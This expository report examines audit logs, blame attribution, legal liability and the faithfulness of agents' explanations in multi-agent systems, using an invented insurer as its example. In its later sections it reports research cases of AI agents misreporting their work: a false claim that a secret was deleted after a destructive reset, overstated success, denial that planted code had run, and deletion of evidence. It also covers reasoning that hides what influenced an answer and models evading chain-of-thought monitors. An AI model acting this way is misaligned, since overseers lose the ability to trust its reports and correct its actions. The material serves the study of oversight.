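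Hashing does not hide short, predictable values. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone can hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. If a customer is entitled to have a document deleted, the insurer can delete it from the claims file and leave its hash in the log, which keeps the chain intact. The auditor can no longer read the document after that, so the insurer has to decide in advance which facts about it the log should keep.

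The cost of storing a log depends mostly on what its entries contain. If each claim produced 30 entries of two kilobytes, the insurer's log would grow by 24 megabytes a day, or about nine gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If each claim also had ten megabytes of photographs and the log saved a new copy at three handovers, it would grow by 12 gigabytes a day, or more than four terabytes a year. Storing each photograph once and referring to it by its hash would avoid most of that growth. Leaving out the owner field would save very little, so storage cost is a poor reason to omit it.

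### What a complete, signed log leaves open

Suppose the insurer does all of this, and its log contains every event its software can observe, with all the necessary fields, signatures and a witness. An auditor still cannot conclude from the lack of an entry that nothing happened. An agent may have used a connection that bypasses the logging software, or an employee may have emailed the letter to the firm. In the postmark-mcp case, a log of tool calls would have shown an email going to the intended recipient but not the blind copy to the developer, which was added inside the tool.

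A missing log entry is better evidence that something didn't happen if every possible route passes through a point that writes to the log. The insurer can block all other outgoing connections and compare its log with records it does not control, such as the bank's list of transfers. Nian and colleagues also suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase, because a missing approval entry could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record the approval.

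An entry can also be false from the moment an agent writes it. Suppose the document reader labels a file "builder's invoice" because it overlooks the doctor's letter on the third page. The log then shows that the repair-quote agent received an invoice, and the automatic check shows that the insurer obeyed its rule. The signature is valid, but it proves only that the label has not changed since the agent wrote it. Someone has to open the file to find the error. Similarly, a log can preserve an agent's justification word for word whether or not it is faithful to the agent's actual reasoning.

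The insurer's log can prove that the letter reached the outside firm's computers, but not what happened to it there, including whether a person read it, whether the firm kept a copy or whether the firm used it to train a model. The firm's own log may help, but it too could have missing or false entries.

Finally, a log does not show what would have happened if events had gone differently. Suppose the customer from day 50 asks whether the insurer would have paid the claim in full without the repair-quote agent. The log shows that the estimate arrived before the decision, but the coordinator might have reached the same decision without it. The insurer could rerun the claim many times, with and without the estimate, using the old versions of its agents and the old list of descriptions. If the coordinator paid in full in 95 of 100 runs without the estimate and in 40 of 100 with it, the estimate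 probably mattered.

A language model's choices vary from run to run, so even that result would show how the system tends to behave but could not prove what the coordinator would have done on that occasion. The rerun also requires the insurer to have kept working copies of its old agents, which few companies would do just to support a log. Both problems limit how far an investigator can use even a complete log to assign blame when several agents contributed to a bad decision.

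## Who is responsible when agents from several owners act together

Suppose the insurer has a complete log and finds that it paid a claim wrongly. It then has to establish which agent's action led to the payment (what Reid and colleagues call causal attribution) and which person or organisation must answer for that agent (principal attribution). An investigation can succeed at one and fail at the other.

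The log may show clearly, for instance, that the payment agent sent the same transfer twice. But if the claims and refunds departments share the account it uses, the log does not show on whose authority it sent the second one. It is usually clear that the outside firm is responsible for the repair-quote agent, but it may be hard to show that the agent's estimate led to the payment.

### Three ways causal attribution fails

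Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which the search for a cause can fail:

- *Incomplete record*: the log lacks some of the steps, or different companies hold parts of it that nobody can join.
- *Hidden decisive step*: the log is complete, but investigators cannot tell which of its many steps caused the failure.
- *Diffuse causation*: no decisive step exists, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable.

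Reid and colleagues treat incomplete records and hidden steps as record-keeping problems. This is doubtful for hidden steps, because software in recent experiments often picked the wrong step even with the whole log. No log can resolve diffuse causation, where Reid and colleagues say investigators can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

### A wrong payment in which no agent made a mistake

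In an invented example from day 52, a customer claims €9,000 to repair a roof after a storm. Half of the damage is ordinary wear, which the policy does not cover, so the insurer should pay €4,500, but it pays the full €9,000.

The coordinator asked the repair-quote agent what it would cost to repair the roof in the photographs, and the agent gave a good estimate of €9,000. The new version of the fraud scorer returned 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also reasonable because the customer had sent a genuine invoice and hidden nothing. The coordinator then followed its instructions to pay the claim if the estimate matched the invoice and the score was below 0.5, and otherwise to pass it to a person.

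Any one of three changes would have prevented the payment. Without the repair-quote agent, the coordinator would have had no estimate to match and would have passed the claim on. The old fraud scorer, which gave higher scores to claims for old roofs, would have returned 0.55, above the 0.5 threshold for human review. Lowering that threshold to 0.4 would also have sent the claim to a person. Considering what would have happened otherwise therefore identifies three causes but doesn't establish who was responsible. The main problem was that no agent had the job of separating storm damage from wear.

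*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary fraud detection. A transaction scores 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for review, and goes through. If it later proves fraudulent, the model may have scored it badly, the threshold may have been wrong for that kind of transaction, or the model and threshold may have been poorly matched. In the insurer's system, the score and the threshold can also change on different dates, with different people approving each change.

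The insurer can still decide who is accountable. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves changes, so accountability does not depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards. If the insurer had made its head of claims accountable for the payment rule, she would have to explain the €4,500 even though no agent had broken an instruction.

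### Who&When: how researchers define the faulty step

When an agent did make a mistake, software may be able to find it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first well-known benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and step for each failure, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

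The benchmark rests on a counterfactual definition. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, adjust the later steps accordingly, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds. A run can have several decisive mistakes:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}.$$

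The correct answer in the benchmark is the earliest of them. This is a sensible convention for an engineer deciding where to start repairs, but a poor rule for assigning blame, because it always puts the blame on the earlier agent, even when a later agent's whole job was to catch the error. For the claim on day 52, $C(\tau)$ is empty because its definition covers only mistakes.

The best method Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

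### Results from 2026

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which steps used the results of which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, but another agent overlooked a film in it when comparing two rankings at step 16, so the final answer at step 19 was wrong. The method blamed step 16, as the human experts had.

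*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, following handovers between agents and recurring numbers or names. A language model then reads the steps found this way in detail and the rest only in outline. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) locates the error without a language model. It learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty log entry from the others in the same run.

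These are some of the best results:

| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 natural | best of 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | the same 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 300 with an inserted error | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 with an inserted error | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |
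| TraceElephant | 218 natural | Duan and colleagues | not reported | 27.1% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 long runs | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The agent figures for Who&When Pro cover only runs with several agents. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a frontier model, Luo and colleagues identified the correct agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures and the correct step in 46.2%.

The same method is much less accurate on long logs. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the right step in 54.8% of the Who&When runs that averaged about nine steps, but in only 29.3% of those that averaged 52. The LongRCA runs average 156 steps, and there the model also had to work without the correct answer to the task. An insurer that knows a payment was wrong has an easier job than the model had on LongRCA, although a claim with 30 tool calls already has well over nine steps.

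### Why high scores on inserted errors can mislead

The highest scores in the table are on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable than those from an expert's reading of a log. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them.

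But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from one of the benchmark's systems, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A program could therefore find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content. In another system the reasoning continued to the end, yet a simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation, and so could not check it against the rest of the run, still found 95.2% of the errors.

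Models can learn these traces. Xu and Gao trained small language models on the labels, and the models found nearly every error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, was right only 58.8% of the time before the change, but its accuracy fell by just 4.2 points.

This casts more doubt on the 90.9% reported by Duan and colleagues than on the 80.3% reported by Deng and colleagues, who used general models without training them on the labels. Duan and colleagues' program works much like the simple classifier in the audit, which may partly explain why its score fell to 27.1% on natural failures. Those runs were also longer, averaging 27 steps rather than six, and the program had far fewer of them to learn from.

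The insurer should also ask how well such a program handles agents it has never seen. Duan and colleagues trained theirs on all but one of eight agent frameworks and tested it on the one left out. Over all runs, it found 49.0% of the faulty steps, while always blaming the last step would have found 49.4%. When each framework counts equally, the program did better, at 55.0% against 29.1%. Still, a program trained on the insurer's logs from the first 29 days could do noticeably worse once the repair-quote agent's entries appear in the logs.

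The choice of score also matters, especially when several agents are at fault. The Aegis benchmark asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Some disagreement about the cause of a failure may be unavoidable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, and that a language model asked repeatedly will produce a range of them. An insurer could therefore run an attribution tool ten times. Ten different answers would hint that the failure had no single cause, though the answers could also be guesses.

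For now, these tools are best at showing a person where to look. On CatchBench, a set of 126 natural failures with about nine steps each, Duan and colleagues' tool ranked the faulty step first 37.5% of the time and in the top three 77.8% of the time. That saves an engineer some reading, and a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes, but the insurer could not reasonably withhold money from the outside firm on the same evidence.

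### Settling responsibility before anything goes wrong

Because causes are often hard to find, several proposals assign responsibility in advance. The simplest gives every agent a persistent identity tied to a named owner. Reid and colleagues want a separate identity for each running copy, since two copies of the fraud scorer may do different things. They also advise against agents borrowing employees' accounts. If an agent works for several principals, the log has to record which one it was serving on each task.

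Agent identities work between companies only if both companies trust the issuer. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to everyone, and an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult because no central body can notify everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly avoid this problem but do not suit agents that run for months.

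A second approach is to narrow permissions at each delegation. Ibrahim and Li base their version on contract law, where a delegation involves the party that hands over a duty, the party that takes it on, and the party entitled to the result. In the insurer's case, the party entitled to the result is the customer, who is owed a proper decision however many agents handle her claim. They consider OAuth, the usual standard for letting an app act on a user's behalf, a poor fit because the contents of its tokens cannot be changed once issued and a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside one another.

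Reid and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with fixed permissions. A company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller is another company, and the buyer's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, but not the payment on day 52, which was within every agent's permissions.

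In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as dividing up work and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. They worry that when each agent in a long chain carries out any request that breaks no obvious rule, a small misunderstanding will pass down the whole chain. They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which agents question a permitted but ambiguous request or ask a person. On day 52, the repair-quote agent might have replied that part of the damage looked old and asked whether to include it.

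Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for what it did. If the coordinator passes accountability to the repair-quote agent, the outside firm is therefore the one that must answer, and it has to have agreed to that.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, propose linked records called commitments. Each one lists the two agents, the result one wants from the other, the terms, and a status such as requested, agreed or violated. An agent that accepts a task must complete it and report problems. The agent that delegated the task must monitor it and step in if it fails, and it keeps its own duties towards whoever gave it the work. In the paper's tests, teams using commitments scored 10.2 points higher on a measure of responsibility and up to 18.7 points higher on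 the tasks.

That measure combines how much of the work agents completed with how they handled errors that a tool or the environment reported. No tool reports an error when the insurer overpays for a roof, so we can infer little about such cases from the gain. The records also assign responsibility to agents, so an investigator still needs to know who owns an agent to trace responsibility to a person or company.

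The proposals differ most in what happens when the set of agents changes during a task:

| Proposal | An agent joins midway | An agent leaves midway |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to an owner | It needs an identity and a named owner before its first action | Its owner still answers for what it did, if the record survives |
| Narrowing permissions | It can do nothing until another agent delegates to it, and never gets more than that agent had | Its authority ends, and anything it passed on should fail at the next check |
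| Tomašev and colleagues | The delegating agent has to weigh the cost and risk of using an unfamiliar partner | The parties need a rule for who takes back the responsibility it held |
| Nguyen and colleagues | It has no duty until it accepts a commitment | The delegating agent closes the violated commitment and may give the work to another; commitments that depended on it end too |

Only commitments deal directly with unfinished work. When the policy checker leaves on day 60, every claim waiting for it would have an open commitment, and the coordinator would have to find a replacement or report the failure. For this to work, somebody has to mark the commitment as violated, which the insurer could automate with a deadline.

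### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The insurer is both provider and deployer of its coordinator, because it built the coordinator for its own use. The outside firm is the provider of the repair-quote agent if that agent counts as a system in its own right. The Act does not settle whether it does, since it has no separate category for agents or multi-agent systems.

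Most of the Act's rules on logs and supervision apply only to high-risk systems. In insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies as high-risk uses, so the rules would apply to a similar system that assessed applicants for health insurance. The list does not mention claims for storm damage, so the rules probably do not apply to the invented insurer's system.

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A provider that builds in another company's AI tools or components needs a written agreement giving it the information and technical access required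 to comply. For a high-risk system, this requirement would give the insurer a stronger basis for asking the outside firm for logs.

The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The original text started the rules for the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company therefore has to check the current consolidated text instead of relying on the dates printed in 2024.

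### Whether registering an agent is a substantial modification

Under the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose an insurer buys a coordinator for health-insurance applications from a vendor and then registers an agent that estimates future medical costs.

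There is a good case that this change is substantial, because the new agent can influence decisions about applicants, receives sensitive data, and falls outside the vendor's tests. If replacing the model requires a new assessment, adding a second model with just as much influence probably should too.

The insurer could reply that the vendor designed the coordinator to accept new agents, so additions were part of the plan. The Act offers some support for this argument. For systems that continue to learn after launch, it exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented. The coordinator does not learn from new registrations, so that exemption applies only by analogy, but the general definition also excludes planned changes. Some additions also have no important effect, such as an agent that converts dates into a standard format.

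The better reading is that registration alone does not decide the question. If the vendor assessed a defined class of agents with fixed permissions and tests, adding one from that class is probably a planned change. A manual that allows "any compatible agent" should not be enough, because nobody can assess the compliance of completely unspecified agents. On that reading, the insurer in the example would risk becoming the provider of the whole system when it registers the cost estimator.

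Responsibility is harder to assign when an update comes from outside. If the estimator's owner replaces its model, the system may change substantially without the insurer or the vendor doing anything. A contract that requires advance notice of changes would at least let someone consider the legal question before the change is made.

### Whether strict liability makes the search for a cause unnecessary

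A lawyer might object that nobody needs to find the faulty agent if the law makes one party pay regardless of fault. The victim would then receive compensation without anyone having to reconstruct the chain of events.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, goes some way in this direction. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

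The new directive also covers software that changes after sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification under their control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, so she would not have to work out whether the coordinator or the repair-quote agent was at fault.

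The objection is therefore right about some victims, but strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume either point when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and can presume a defect when the defendant withholds relevant evidence. Defendants can try to rebut these presumptions, but they need good records to do so.

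The directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the victim did not use for work. A customer whose valid claim the insurer rejects has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. It does not cover a breach of privacy as such either, so the customer whose medical letter reached the outside firm would have to rely on data protection law. In both cases the insurer is the obvious party to pursue, because the customer has a contract with it and did not choose its agents.

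After the customer has her money, the companies still have to divide the cost. Suppose the insurer pays €10,000 in compensation and wants half of it back from the outside firm. Without an agreed formula, the two will argue about which agent caused the harm, with the same incomplete logs as before. They could avoid this by fixing their shares in the contract. For instance, the firm could pay for errors in its estimates and the insurer for everything else, but someone would still have to show that an estimate was wrong. A fixed percentage for every loss would remove the need for that proof, but it would give the firm less reason to improve its agent.

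Compensation also doesn't fix the fault. If the fault affects 1% of claims, the insurer will make the same mistake on about four more claims the next day. Investigating the payment on day 52 won't identify a culprit, but it does show that, before the coordinator pays, someone needs to check whether the storm caused the damage.

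## What natural-language justifications can and cannot show

After the wrong payment on day 52, the insurer's head of claims could ask the coordinator why it paid. She would have an answer within seconds, and it would be much easier to read than the log. But what led the language model to write that answer may differ from what led it to pay.

### Four texts and four questions

Four kinds of text can pass for an explanation of what the system did. The *coordinator's reason* is its statement of why it chose an agent. A *worker agent's report* describes what that agent did. *Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before it acts or answers. A *summary* is a model's account of the whole claim, written afterwards for people.

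An auditor can ask whether each justification is faithful (the factors it names really produced the decision), whether it is true, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether anyone can check it against other evidence.

| Text | Faithful? | True? | Complete? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's reason: "I chose this agent because it is the most accurate" | Did accuracy decide the choice? | Is the agent the most accurate? | Did its place in the list matter too? | Change the list and rerun; compare old estimates with final bills |
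| Worker agent's report: "I estimated €9,000 from all 12 photographs" | Did the estimate come from the photographs or from the builder's invoice? | Did the agent open all 12? | Were some too blurred to use? | Look up which files the agent opened |
| Written reasoning: "The estimate matches the invoice, so I will pay" | Did the match lead to the payment? | Do the amounts match? | Did the low fraud score matter too? | Change the estimate and rerun; compare the amounts |
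| Summary: "We paid after a full check of cover" | Did the check lead to the payment? | Did anyone check cover? | Was part of the damage ordinary wear? | Look for the policy checker's entry in the log |

The answers can differ for the same text. The claim that an agent was chosen because it is the most accurate can be true about the agent but unfaithful, if the coordinator picked it because it came first in the list. The same claim can be faithful but false if the coordinator relied on an accuracy figure that the provider had invented for the agent card. The report on the 12 photographs may be true and still leave out that four of them were useless. A statement that is easy to check, such as the number of files an agent opened, can still be wrong.

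Which question matters most depends on who is asking. A customer whose claim the insurer rejected needs to know whether the stated ground is true and whether the policy supports it, but she may not care how the model reached the decision. An engineer who wants to predict the coordinator's later decisions needs a faithful reason, one that describes what actually caused the decision, because the same causes will affect the later ones.

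### Swapping two listings

Suppose the insurer is considering a second repair-quote agent and tests it in a copy of the system. Agent A comes first in the list and agent B second. For one storm claim, the coordinator chooses A and gives A's better accuracy as its reason. When an engineer swaps the two listings and reruns the claim with nothing else changed, the coordinator chooses B.

In the earlier notation for the coordinator's choice, the first list is $D = (d_A, d_B)$, the second is $D' = (d_B, d_A)$, and the test found

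$$f_\theta(x, D) = A, \qquad f_\theta(x, D') = B.$$

The coordinator chose different agents in the two runs, although the agents' accuracy and the information about it on their cards were the same in both. Accuracy, the stated reason, therefore did not alone determine the choice.

This conclusion holds only if the engineer has turned off the model's randomness. Otherwise, a coordinator that picks A 70% of the time in either order will choose different agents in 42% of pairs of runs ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$), so a single changed choice is weak evidence that order matters.

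Even if swapping the agents' order cleanly flips the choice, accuracy may still have mattered. The two agents may be so close in accuracy that order only broke a tie, or accuracy may have ruled out a third agent earlier. The test also covers only one claim. If the coordinator had stayed with A, its stated reason could still have been unfaithful, because flattering language on A's card might have decided the choice both times.

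To find out how much each factor matters, the engineer has to vary both and repeat the runs many times. In this invented result, the coordinator handles the claim 100 times in each of four arrangements, with the usual randomness. The numbers are the times it chose A:

| | A listed first | A listed second |
|---|---|---|
| A's card has the better accuracy figure | 90 | 30 |
| B's card has the better accuracy figure | 80 | 20 |

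Moving A to first place adds 60 choices in both rows, while the better accuracy figure adds only 10 in both columns. Chance makes each effect uncertain by about eight choices, so accuracy probably has some influence, but far less than order. A reason that mentions only accuracy would then omit the main factor. Wang's experiments found order effects about this large in two small models, so the insurer should not assume its own coordinator is free of them.

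The table describes how one version of the model tends to handle one claim with one list. If the insurer registers a third agent, all four numbers may change.

### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers have used the same logic on language models since 2023. They add something to a question that should not affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the addition. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main steps. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. That same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

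In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The acknowledgement rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that drew on the model's own supposed earlier answers. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

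In these experiments, an acknowledgement could appear anywhere in the model's reasoning. The insurer is more likely to see only the final answer, with a sentence or two of explanation. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the two. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, software searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint:

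| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases, compared with about one eighth for someone who also read the reasoning. An insurer that stores the coordinator's stated reason but discards its reasoning therefore loses the more informative of the two texts.

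DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases in the second, the words appeared in its reasoning and not in its answer. A model can therefore reason openly and still give people an answer that hides what influenced it.

The percentages are rough because the search can match a word such as "source" or "pattern" in long reasoning when it doesn't refer to the hint, and it misses hints that the model paraphrased. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced it. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

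An insurer also cannot assume that these results apply to its coordinator, because the models were answering exam questions with planted hints, not choosing agents, and several newer generations of models have come out since. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This suggests that a model might be especially unlikely to mention an agent's place in a list, which looks harmless.

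Faithfulness can also change from one version of a model to the next. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos Preview was more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to have the problem. If the insurer has measured how faithful its coordinator's reasons are, it has to do so again after changing the model.

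### Reports of success that are false

For a worker agent's report, the simpler question is whether the agent did what it reported. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break the agents.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, and he had to reinstall the agent's mail software. A day later, when he asked the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it, it wrote publicly that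 "Nuclear options work", so the false report reached other readers.

Shapira and colleagues document several cases in which agents' reports contradicted what had actually happened. They were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often these occurred, and the agents ran on early software with very broad permissions.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents with the records of the agents' work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. The paper calls such claims "unfaithful", but it tested whether the reports were true and supported, not whether the agents named the causes of their decisions. A report may contain many claims, so the share of individual claims that were false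 or unsupported could be much smaller than 37%.

In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent changed a program so that it would create missing database tables and reported that this solved the problem. The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every command that was supposed to create a table. The programmer found out only by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve a challenged claim.

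An agent's report can contradict an independent log. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), coding agents set off planted code in 62 trials. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem. In three of those, the agent denied that the code had run, although logs outside the agents' control recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. In one trial the agent had also deleted the file that the code left behind, so inspecting the computer afterwards would not have revealed what happened.

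Software can do much of the checking if it has the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The insurer could run such a detector on the document reader's reports but not on the repair-quote agent's, because the outside firm holds that agent's records.

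The insurer could test an outside agent with tasks that cannot be done. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that a reported success on an impossible task must be wrong, so the tester doesn't need to see how the agent worked. The insurer might send the repair-quote agent a claim with 12 blank image files and ask for an estimate based on the photographs. A good agent would answer that it could see nothing in them. If it returned an estimate of €9,000, the insurer would know that the report was false without seeing the firm's logs.

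### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A true report can still be too thin to work with. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, recorded coding agents on 37 tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which tests had failed and which risks remained. Language models then answered the questions from different material:

| What the reader had | Share of questions answered correctly |
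|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning and tool results | 92.7% |

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so most of the missing information was available to anyone who knew what to ask. In one case, an agent had noticed that a change could crash a website for some users after they changed their password. Its reports did not explain when this would happen, so a supervisor who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask.

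When a report had mentioned a point without enough detail, adding another mention made no measurable difference to readers' scores, while adding evidence raised them by 19 percentage points over the mention alone. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the evidence, which probably inflated the gain, but it makes sense that evidence helps more than another mention. For example, a claims handler learns very little from "some photographs were unclear", but she can act on "photographs 4, 7 and 9 do not show the roof, so the price for the north side comes from the builder's invoice".

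Xu and colleagues used models as readers, and models do not get tired or defer to a confident tone in the way people might. Evidence about people is more anecdotal. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a programmer relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code did not have. They also cite research in which AI judges took confident closing language as a sign that an agent had finished its task. In another experiment they cite, however, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task beat a real one less than 1% of the time.

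An explanation can therefore help reviewers or lull them, and the insurer would have to measure which. Suppose its claims handlers review 100 old decisions, of which the insurer knows that ten were wrong. One group sees the coordinator's explanations and the other does not. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 90 | 85 | 89 |
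| Wrong decisions stopped, out of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Correct reviews in total, out of 100 | 90 | 91 |

The explanations raise the total slightly, and the handlers would probably report finding them useful. But the handlers now let through eight of the ten wrong decisions instead of five. An insurer looking only at the total, or at how often handlers agreed with the coordinator, would conclude that the explanations had improved its supervision.

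### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Justifications can still be useful, because even an unfaithful one can contain claims that someone can check. If the coordinator had written on day 52 that the storm caused all €9,000 of damage, a claims handler could have compared that statement with the photographs and seen the old, worn tiles. This check would have worked even if the statement didn't describe the real cause of the payment.

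Written reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can monitor models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They recommend combining this monitoring with other safeguards, because it misses some misbehaviour and changes in how developers build models could make the reasoning less informative.

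The argument is strongest for hard tasks. A model that has to work through many steps may need to write them down, much as a person needs paper for a long calculation. If any of those steps are harmful, an overseer can then read them. The argument is also stronger if models are poor at controlling what they write, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026.

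By December, both supports had weakened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's latest findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models the institute had tested reached about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider variety of tasks, gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes.

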